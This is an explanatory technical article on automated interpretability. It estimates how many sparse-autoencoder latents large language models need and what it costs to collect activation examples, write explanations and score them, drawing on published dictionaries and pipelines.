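# The cost and throughput of automated interpretability for large models and dictionaries

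## What does an automated labelling pipeline do?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. Researchers want these descriptions so they can learn how a model arrives at its answers, and they also hope to find faults, such as a tendency to deceive, that are hard to detect from its outputs. They used to inspect the parts by hand, one at a time, but a large language model has millions of them. In an automated labelling pipeline, a language model writes a short description of each part, and the same model or another tests whether the description is accurate.

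An automated labelling pipeline starts from the activations of the model under study, called the subject model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. In the feed-forward layers, each number belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. A neuron is active on a token when its value there is high.

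Describing a model's neurons one by one is difficult because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing as a combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but the overlap does little harm because only a few of the things turn up in any one passage.

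Developers also can't easily train models to stop mixing meanings in one neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, and the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain why with a toy example in which four situations are equally likely, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

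A sparse autoencoder takes the mixture apart afterwards. It is a small network that rewrites the subject model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. For an activation vector x,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a particular combination of neurons), and each f(x) is a number that says how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many nonzero f's. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, still give essentially this definition, though some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of entries per input.

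The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent (many papers say "feature"). A latent is active on a token when its f is above zero, which is rare. Latents that never or almost never activate are called dead latents. In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents were not active on any of 100 million examples.

### One latent, three stages

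*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline that many later projects resemble and illustrates it with a single latent. The latent activates on snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", but not on snippets about frozen pizzas or kindergarten.

Finding those snippets is the first stage, activation collection. The researchers run a large body of text through the subject model and its sparse autoencoder and record where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, split into stretches of 256 tokens. One run covers every latent in the dictionary, but some latents yield few or no examples. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, an average of 30% of the latents in each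 layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. Many of those inactive latents were not really dead, since the inactive share depends a good deal on the text used. It fell to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, and to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

In the second stage, labelling, a language model called the explainer receives a selection of the activating passages and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. For the latent above, the explanation was "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a clause about returns, reversals and shifts. The short passages keep the prompt small, but a latent that depends on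 something several paragraphs back will probably get a poor explanation.

The third stage is scoring. A second model (or the same one in a second role), called the scorer, receives the explanation and passages the explainer never saw, and uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. In the illustration, the scorer gets five new snippets. It correctly picks three, including "We needed to go back-to", and rejects the other two, one of which is about a baritone.

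In detection, the scorer identifies which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, the oldest of the three methods, the scorer predicts the activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

The three scoring methods differ greatly in how much text the scorer has to process. For 100 test passages, Paulo and colleagues count about 17,000 input tokens for detection and 19,600 for fuzzing. Simulation takes about 105,000 if the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt are available, but providers of the leading closed models do not offer them. Without them, simulation goes token by token and takes about 497,000.

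Scoring matters because a fluent explanation can easily be wrong. In a July 2024 post on an earlier version of this pipeline, EleutherAI, the research group behind it, gave the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many false cases as well as every true one, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't". Both would look fine to a reader who saw only a few activating passages. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate if it predicts activation on unseen positive and negative passages, and stronger only if it also survives counterexamples and separates the latent from similar ones. A pipeline that stops after the second stage, before scoring, is cheaper but produces only weak evidence.

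Some latents fit this scheme badly because their role is to influence what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes the subject model towards words about reputation and has no simple description based on the preceding text. They test explanations of such latents by forcing the latent on, letting the subject model generate text, and measuring how much easier the explanation is to guess from the result. This requires running the subject model again during scoring, whereas detection, fuzzing and simulation need only stored passages.

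### From neurons to dictionaries

The three stages were in use before dictionaries were. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied them directly to neurons. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain GPT-2 XL, a four-year-old model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, gave GPT-4 the excerpts that most activated each neuron, and scored the resulting explanations by simulation.

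OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. According to its summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The summary also lists expense among the method's limitations and describes the procedure as "quite compute intensive", even though the subject model was small and old.

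The scores also fell as the subject model grew. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, write that they "plummet", while a larger explainer raised them only slowly. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of a network may be harder to explain. A larger subject model therefore costs more to cover, because it has more neurons, and yields worse explanations. The absolute scores are dated, since any current explainer is far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023. But a better explainer would help only to a limited extent with a neuron that responds to a mix of citations, dialogue and Korean, because no short and accurate description of it exists.

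Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, by alternately writing an explanation and adjusting the combination to fit it better. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gap arises because the search optimised the same score used to judge it, but the result still suggested that individual neurons were the wrong thing to explain.

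Sparse autoencoders find such directions without using explanations, which makes the comparison fairer. Bricken and colleagues published theirs five months later, in October 2023. One of their latents is active on Arabic script. Arabic text was 0.13% of the training tokens, but it made up 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of it Arabic, so someone reading through the neurons would not have noticed that the model had anything specific to Arabic.

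They chose that example because it was easy to check, so the broader comparison is better evidence. An annotator scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not even guess at an interpretation. The sample was small and the annotator was one of the paper's authors, but automated scoring also favoured latents, and Paulo and colleagues later found latents much more interpretable than neurons in far larger models. Results like these led most researchers to move to dictionaries, though some have since argued for neurons again.

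Moving from neurons to dictionary latents changed the cost of labelling, because the subject model's design fixes the number of neurons, while researchers choose the size of a dictionary. They have tended to choose large ones. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons.

### The cost formula

The bill for a labelling project has one part that the project pays once and another that it pays for every latent:

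**total = collection + N × (cost of explaining + m × cost of testing one example)**

N is the number of latents and m is the number of test examples per latent. Under full coverage, N is the number of live latents in all of the subject model's dictionaries. Under on-demand labelling, researchers explain a latent only when an investigation needs it, so N is the number of latents explained that way. The collection term grows with the size of the subject model and the amount of text, but it does not contain N because a single run gathers examples for all of the latents.

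EleutherAI measured about 960 input tokens to explain one latent and about 780 to run detection or fuzzing on five examples, or roughly 156 per example. At that rate, testing an explanation takes more input than writing it once there are more than about six examples, and about 16 times as much at 100 examples. This calculation counts only input tokens and ignores any savings from reusing repeated text.

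Any realistic m is therefore a small sample. A more thorough method would predict every latent at every token and test how well the predictions could replace the real activations. Bricken and colleagues estimated the cost of doing this for a layer with 100,000 latents, with a model like Claude 2 or GPT-4 as the scorer. At October 2023 prices, a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000, and a proper evaluation would need many contexts.

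Cost, in money or compute, is separate from throughput, the number of latents a project processes per hour. In EleutherAI's 2024 timings, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B running on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, took 3.1 seconds to write an explanation and 4.3 seconds to run a test of five examples. If the card handles one request at a time and each latent gets 100 test examples in batches of five, each latent would take about 89 seconds. At that rate, the card would process about 40 latents an hour and take 2.8 years to process a million. With only five test examples per latent, a million would take 86 days.

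A thousand such cards would finish the longer job in just over a day at roughly the same cost, since they would use the same number of card-hours. Each latent can be explained independently, so a project with enough chips, or a high enough rate limit from a model provider, can reach almost any throughput. The total cost falls only when one of the terms in the formula does.

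## How many latents does a large model need?

Researchers choose a dictionary's width, and the widest dictionaries that developers have described for large models hold between 16 and 34 million latents. The team that trained the widest one thought it was probably orders of magnitude too small. Good evidence supports a much larger N in the cost formula, but it doesn't establish a specific value, and a model may not contain a definite number of latents to find.

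### The dictionaries built so far

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) described three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. All three decompose the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, at one layer halfway through the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) reported OpenAI's dictionary for a single layer of GPT-4.

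The open releases have narrower dictionaries but many more of them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for five sizes of Gemma 3. Llama Scope, a 2024 suite for Llama 3.1 8B, has 256 dictionaries with about 33,000 or 131,000 latents each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers the residual stream in every layer of seven models.

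Anthropic's more recent work uses a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing its activations. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

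The last column gives the share of dead latents where there is a comparable figure.

| Source | Subject model | Sites | Latents | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, one layer | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, one layer | 16 million | 7% |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B | 16,000 to 1 million per dictionary, over 30 million in all | – |
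| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer | 33,000 or 131,000 per dictionary | – |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Feed-forward outputs, all layers jointly | 0.3 to 30 million in all | – |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three sites in every layer | 16,000 or 262,000 per dictionary, up to 1 million at four layers | – |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models, up to 35B | Residual stream, every layer | 33,000 to 131,000 per dictionary | Negligible in almost all |

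Width can overstate N considerably, because dead latents need no explanation. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, which left their widest dictionary with only about 12 million live latents. Gao and colleagues used the same cutoff and lost far fewer. They initialised the part of the autoencoder that detects each direction to match the part that writes it back, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without measures like these, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests. Their GPT-4 dictionary was half as wide as Templeton and colleagues' widest but had more live latents, roughly 15 million by calculation.

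The dictionaries in the open suites look small individually, but a full set across layers has millions of latents. For Gemma 3 27B, one set of 262,000-latent dictionaries covers three sites in each of 62 layers, which multiplies out to about 49 million latents. *Qwen-Scope* has about 5.2 million for its 27-billion-parameter model at one sparsity setting.

There are far fewer neurons than latents. Multiplying the layers by the hidden units per layer in the published designs gives about 459,000 neurons for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.3 million for the 70B version and 6.7 million for the 405B version. The 405B model has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B model but only 15 times as many neurons. Gemma 2 9B has about 602,000 neurons by the same calculation. One set of its 131,000-latent dictionaries, with one dictionary at each of three sites in each of the 42 layers, has 16.5 million latents, about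 27 times the number of neurons.

### The argument from reconstruction error

If a dictionary is too small, it rebuilds the activations badly. Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as a dictionary for GPT-4 widens. Their autoencoder is one of those that keep a fixed number of latents, k, on each token, so they could vary k and the width n separately. On their scale, an error of 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Their fitted law is

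**L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)**

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second does not contain n, so it is a floor that extra latents can't lower. For k = 32, the formula reduces to approximately

**L(n) = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20**

By this calculation, the error is 0.42 with 131,000 latents, 0.36 with a million, 0.30 with 16 million and 0.25 with a billion. The last two figures are extrapolations. The law was fitted without OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary because OpenAI lacked the compute to train it to convergence. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents. With 128 active latents per token, it takes about 23 times as many, because extra width helps more when the autoencoder can use more latents at once.

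The law gives a value of N only after someone decides how much error is acceptable. To judge this, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the 16-million-latent reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An older measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, finds that the same reconstruction recovers 98.2% of the performance. That measure is too generous because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Given the fall to 10% of the compute, it is hard to call the dictionary complete, even for one layer.

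Larger subject models also need wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training method, with k, the number of active latents, fixed at 32. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened, so the gap in latents needed grows as the target error gets lower. Some of this gap may come from holding k fixed, since 32 active latents are a tighter limit for a model that represents more things at once.

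*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a similar trend in the number of interpretable latents. Its method found 433 in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 times as many in a model 16 times the size. This is weaker evidence because the models come from different families and the researchers adjusted the settings for each one.

None of these results shows how to add up N over a whole model. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that OpenAI fitted its law at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Other layers may have different exponents and floors.

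### The argument from rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues looked for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had clearly learned and checked whether each had its own latent. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write explanations for them. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

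The missing concepts tended to be rare. The researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated how often each name appeared in text like the dictionaries' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent were roughly the same for all three dictionaries.

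For the widest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, the threshold is therefore a little below one appearance in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65% of the entries were dead, as in Anthropic's largest run, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion entries. At OpenAI's rate of 7%, it would need about 1.1 billion.

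Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law. In many collections, the nth most common item appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If training gives latents to the common concepts first, the rarest concept covered by a dictionary with N live latents will have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

A billion is only an illustration, since the frequency of one in a billion is arbitrary, but it is a reasonable frequency to care about. A concept that rare would appear about 15,000 times in 15 trillion tokens, a typical training set for the larger open models of 2024, which is plenty for a model to learn something about it. But the usual test for dead latents, which uses a sample of 10 million tokens, would nearly always discard a good latent for the concept, because on average only one in a hundred such samples would contain it. Finding examples to explain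 the latent would also mean searching a lot of text.

Full coverage may not need this many latents, for several reasons. One is that a concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone who read the explanations of both latents could recover the concept, but an automated search for "New York City" would probably miss it.

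It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. Anthropic trained its dictionaries on data very similar to Sonnet's own, so the experiment can't separate the two. If the dictionary's data matters more, researchers interested in one subject could train a modest dictionary on text about it instead of one with a billion latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which specialised sampling improved access to rare concepts, but this helps only when researchers know which subject to sample. All the tested concepts were also single-word names, which are easy to count in text. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for concepts with no fixed wording, such as an intention to deceive.

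*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, estimates a smaller number from the model's capacity. Some theory and experiments suggest that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of the width of its residual stream. The post guesses a width of about 8,200 for Sonnet, which gives 67 million latents. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because Anthropic has not published the real width and the scaling rule does not give the constant of proportionality. If the estimate is roughly right, a billion-latent dictionary would mostly divide a much smaller set of latents more finely.

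### Is there a complete list to find?

Templeton and colleagues found that a wider dictionary both adds latents for new concepts and splits existing latents into more specific ones. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest. Some of the growth in N therefore comes from splitting, which wouldn't happen if the model had a fixed list of latents.

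Splitting may make labels more precise, since San Francisco gets eleven explanations instead of one, but explaining it costs eleven times as much, and the reconstruction error doesn't show whether the extra detail is worth the cost. A related problem, absorption, makes general latents misleading. A specialised latent can activate in place of a general one, so the general latent stays inactive on some examples that fit its explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent is not evidence that the information is absent.

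Lower error also doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible direction. It would be useless because it would be a list of activations with no structure. The floor in their scaling law therefore describes the dictionaries they trained and can't hold at unlimited width.

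The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, also affects which latents it learns. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on the same feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. At that overlap, two such dictionaries would together contain about 223,000 distinct latents. Disagreement on this scale makes it hard to treat any one dictionary as the list of the model's features, though agreement wouldn't prove quality either, since a latent can recur without having a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose found that the instability varied with the type of autoencoder, so better methods may reduce it. McDougall and colleagues included dictionaries with different seeds in *Gemma Scope 2*, so others can study the problem without training their own.

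Dictionaries for different layers also duplicate each other's latents. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they kept picking latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. Multiplying the number of latents per layer by the number of layers therefore overstates N. If a model had 80 layers and each needed 12 million live latents, the total would be 960 million, but many would be repeats. Ameisen and colleagues report that a cross-layer transcoder needs far fewer latents in total than separate transcoders for each layer to reach the same performance.

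So N depends on the method, the width and the acceptable error as well as the subject model. A project could cover every latent in its own dictionaries and still miss much of what the model has learned.

### What the dictionaries cost to train

Dictionaries must be trained before their latents can be labelled, and training a comprehensive set takes a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders for the main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. A single autoencoder takes fairly little compute. At their reported speed, one with 131,000 latents would process 8 billion tokens in about 24 hours on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips.

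Storage was the more unusual burden. Each token produces a separate list of activations at every site, and the researchers saved these lists to train many autoencoders on them. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes per site and layer, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. Keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days still typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the subject model again to regenerate them. For the sequel, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much data, and training more than a trillion parameters.

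Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute an outside group would need to train a cross-layer transcoder. For Gemma 2 2B, training 2 million latents on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For Gemma 2 9B, training 5 million latents on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. The larger run has 2.5 times as many latents but costs 18 times as much, because it also uses more tokens and each latent writes to more and wider layers.

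*Gemma Scope* used the equivalent of at least 35,000 H100-hours, or about $105,000. This conversion assumes that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and that an H100 runs at the speed implied by Anthropic's estimates. It excludes storage and staff costs.

Training compute grows faster than dictionary width because it is proportional to the number of latents, n, multiplied by the number of training tokens, and wider dictionaries need more tokens. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.65, so total compute grows as n^1.65 and a dictionary ten times as wide takes about 45 times as much compute. They add that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually see too few examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a latent needs a fixed number of examples, the tokens must grow in proportion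 to n, and ten times the width would then take 100 times the compute. Repeating the same data doesn't fully substitute for collecting more, so *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of distinct activations separately from the total number of training presentations.

Suppose a dictionary of a billion latents is trained on one layer of a model whose residual stream is 12,000 wide, about the same as GPT-3's. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, and scaling up from that at the slower of the two growth rates gives about 590 billion tokens. By this rough estimate, just computing which latents are active on each token would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 45 times GPT-3's entire training compute. The total would be higher, because the estimate leaves out the rest of the training computation and OpenAI's run had not converged.

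Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every latent in every layer would take much more compute than training the subject model, and called this untenable without more efficient algorithms. They suggested dividing the dictionary into sections and using only some of them on each token, or learning rare latents from less data. Without such savings, training becomes a larger share of the total cost as dictionaries widen, because the labelling cost grows only in proportion to the number of live latents.

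## What does it cost to collect the activation examples?

Published prices for labelling usually leave out activation collection. When EleutherAI priced its pipeline in 2024, for example, it counted only the paid API calls to the explainer and the scorer. Collection happens earlier, on chips that the researchers own or rent.

For today's dictionaries the omission makes little difference, because collection costs between a dollar and a few thousand dollars by the estimates below. It would matter for much wider dictionaries. The cost formula has no N in its collection term, but N still affects the size of the run, because a wider dictionary takes more compute per token and has rarer latents, which need more text. At a billion latents, these two effects bring the cost to about a million dollars for a single layer.

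### Three ways to keep the examples

During collection, the sparse autoencoder's encoder computes how strongly each latent activates on each token. Researchers can save the results in three ways.

Dense storage saves the subject model's activations before they reach the encoder. It takes d numbers per token, where d is the width of the layer. The saved activations work with any dictionary for that layer, including ones trained later. Lieberum and colleagues used dense storage for *Gemma Scope*, but they recommend regenerating activations instead if disk space is limited or the disks are slow. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

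Sparse storage saves the encoder's output without the zeros. On average, fewer than 300 of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary were active on a given token. Saving the zeros too would take about 68 megabytes per token at two bytes per latent. EleutherAI's delphi library, the software behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, uses sparse storage. It saves the text and each activation's strength and location, and splits the files by latent so that a later job can load only the latents it needs. Its documentation recommends at least 10 million tokens.

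A running list keeps only the strongest examples found so far for each latent. When a stronger example turns up, it replaces that latent's weakest one. The size of the list depends on the number of latents, not the amount of text.

The table compares the three for one layer with d = 8,192. The figures are calculated assuming two bytes per number, 300 active latents per token at six bytes each, and 220 examples per latent at ten bytes each. Ten bytes is enough to store an example's position in the text and its activation strength.

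| Design | 100 million tokens, 34 million latents | 40 billion tokens, 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dense storage | 1.6 TB | 655 TB |
| Sparse storage | 180 GB | 72 TB |
| Running list | 75 GB | 2.2 TB |

The running list needs by far the least storage for a large search, but only if it stores positions and the text is kept elsewhere. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected the strongest examples for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The published examples take up 427 GB, or about 0.9 MB per neuron, according to Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*. At that rate, examples for a billion latents would take about 930 TB, or perhaps half that, because Choi and colleagues kept separate examples for positive and negative activations and a latent has only positive ones.

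Collecting only the strongest examples also gives a skewed picture of a latent. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but did not cover weaker activations. Choi and colleagues used only the strongest examples, and they acknowledge that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity.

Anthropic's 2024 post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes a search through 100 million tokens to find examples for millions of latents. The search reads stored activations, so the subject model doesn't have to run again. Each job takes one slice of the text and one slice of the dictionary, and keeps the K strongest tokens for each latent along with 10K random tokens on which the latent is active. A second round of jobs merges the lists.

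The harder part was getting each latent's activations on the tokens around each example. At first, each job handled a group of latents and fetched activations scattered across the whole dataset. Anthropic added a pass in which each job reads one slice of the dataset in order and copies out what each group of latents will need. This writes some of the data twice, but it replaces a huge number of scattered reads with a few long ones.

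### The encoder can cost more than the subject model

A language model takes about 2P operations to process a token, where P is the number of parameters it uses on that token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. A standard encoder multiplies the d activations by a separate set of d weights for each of the N latents, which takes about 2dN operations. The encoder therefore takes dN/P times as many operations as the model.

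A subject model with P = 50 billion and d = 8,192 needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. By calculation, an encoder needs about as many with 6 million latents, 5.6 times as many with 34 million, and about 160 times as many with one billion.

This estimate is for a dictionary at one layer. Each additional layer needs its own encoder, but the subject model still runs only once. In Gemma 2 9B, the encoder for a single dictionary of 131,000 latents takes about 5% as much compute as the model, while encoders for the residual stream in all 42 layers take 2.2 times as much. If an H100 sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $3 an hour, running the model and all 42 encoders on 10 million tokens takes about 20 minutes and costs about a dollar.

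Most latents are inactive on any given token, but the encoder must still compute all of them to determine which are active. Gao and colleagues wrote custom code that skips the zeros in every part of training except the encoder's forward pass, for a theoretical reduction in compute of up to six times. The forward pass still involved every latent and took up much of the remaining compute. Collection consists almost entirely of this pass, so it gains little from their code.

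McDougall and colleagues report that the compute for training a cross-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers in a simple implementation, because of the decoder, which produces the output. Collection doesn't use the decoder, so a cross-layer transcoder still takes about 2dN operations, where N now counts the latents in all layers.

Wide encoders also need a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, the encoder for 34 million latents takes up 557 GB, which fills seven 80 GB H100s. A billion latents would take about 16 TB, or more than 200 chips. A project with fewer chips could load the dictionary one slice at a time and run each slice over the same stored activations, as Anthropic does. This is a good reason to pay for dense storage, since the subject model would otherwise have to run again for every slice.

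Real runs are slower than these formulas suggest, at least when it comes to running the subject model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire needed 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, and the compressed activations took up about 33 TB. Each eight-chip machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in six hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $1,400.

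Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so each chip did roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a fifth of the speed assumed above. To reach even this speed, Goodfire had to modify SGLang, a program for serving language models quickly. It estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken close to a week. SGLang mixes tokens from different documents and splits long documents into pieces, so the new code had to match each activation to its token. It also copied activations to disk in the background so the chips didn't have to wait. The encoder's share of the computation probably runs closer to the assumed speed, because it is one large matrix multiplication.

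### Rare latents need more text

Paulo and colleagues often found too few examples in the 10 million tokens they processed. The table compares their results for two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, and a dash means they gave no figure. RedPajama is the web text from their main test.

| Dictionary | Text | Length of each stretch | Active fewer than 200 times | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
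| 131,000 latents | RedPajama | 1,024 tokens | – | 5% |
| 131,000 latents | The Pile, without copyrighted material | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 latents | RedPajama | 256 tokens | about 10% | – |

Using longer stretches of text improves the results with almost no extra compute, because the number of tokens stays the same. Presumably some latents depend on text that a 256-token stretch cuts off. The choice of text matters even more. The Pile resembles the dictionary's training data more closely than RedPajama does, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary learned more latents specific to that training data. Google hasn't released the data, so outside researchers have to approximate it.

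Reporting results only for latents with enough examples can hide a shortage of examples. The delphi library appears to have omitted dead latents without notice at one point, in which case its average scores described only part of the dictionary.

The amount of text needed to collect examples grows quickly as latents get rarer. If a latent is active once in a billion tokens, collecting the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer would take about 40 billion tokens on average. With that much text, nearly half of such latents would still have fewer than 40 examples by chance, and a 95% chance of getting 40 would take about 51 billion tokens. Collecting 40 examples from different documents would take even more text, because rare subjects tend to come up several times in one document. In their tests of different settings, Paulo and colleagues used another 100 activating examples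 per latent for scoring, which brings the total to 140 examples and about 140 billion tokens.

Wider dictionaries make the search longer because they reach rarer concepts. If the threshold of about 1/N that Templeton and colleagues found holds for them too, the rarest latents need about 40N tokens for 40 examples. Multiplying by the compute per token gives

**collection compute ≈ 40N × (2P + 2dN) = 80PN + 80dN²**

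Once the encoder costs more to run than the model, the N² term dominates, and a dictionary ten times as wide costs almost 100 times as much to search. The next table applies the formula to one layer of the same 50-billion-parameter model, with the H100 speed and price assumed earlier. It assumes that every latent is live and that the text is a random sample, and it excludes storage costs.

| Latents | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
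|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 million | 2.6 | $8 |
| 34 million | 1.4 billion | 500 | $1,500 |
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 370,000 | $1.1 million |

By comparison, writing a billion explanations without scoring them would cost $200,000 at the rate Paulo and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama 3.1 70B. Under these assumptions, collecting examples starts to cost more than writing explanations at about 180 million latents, or at fewer with a cheaper explainer.

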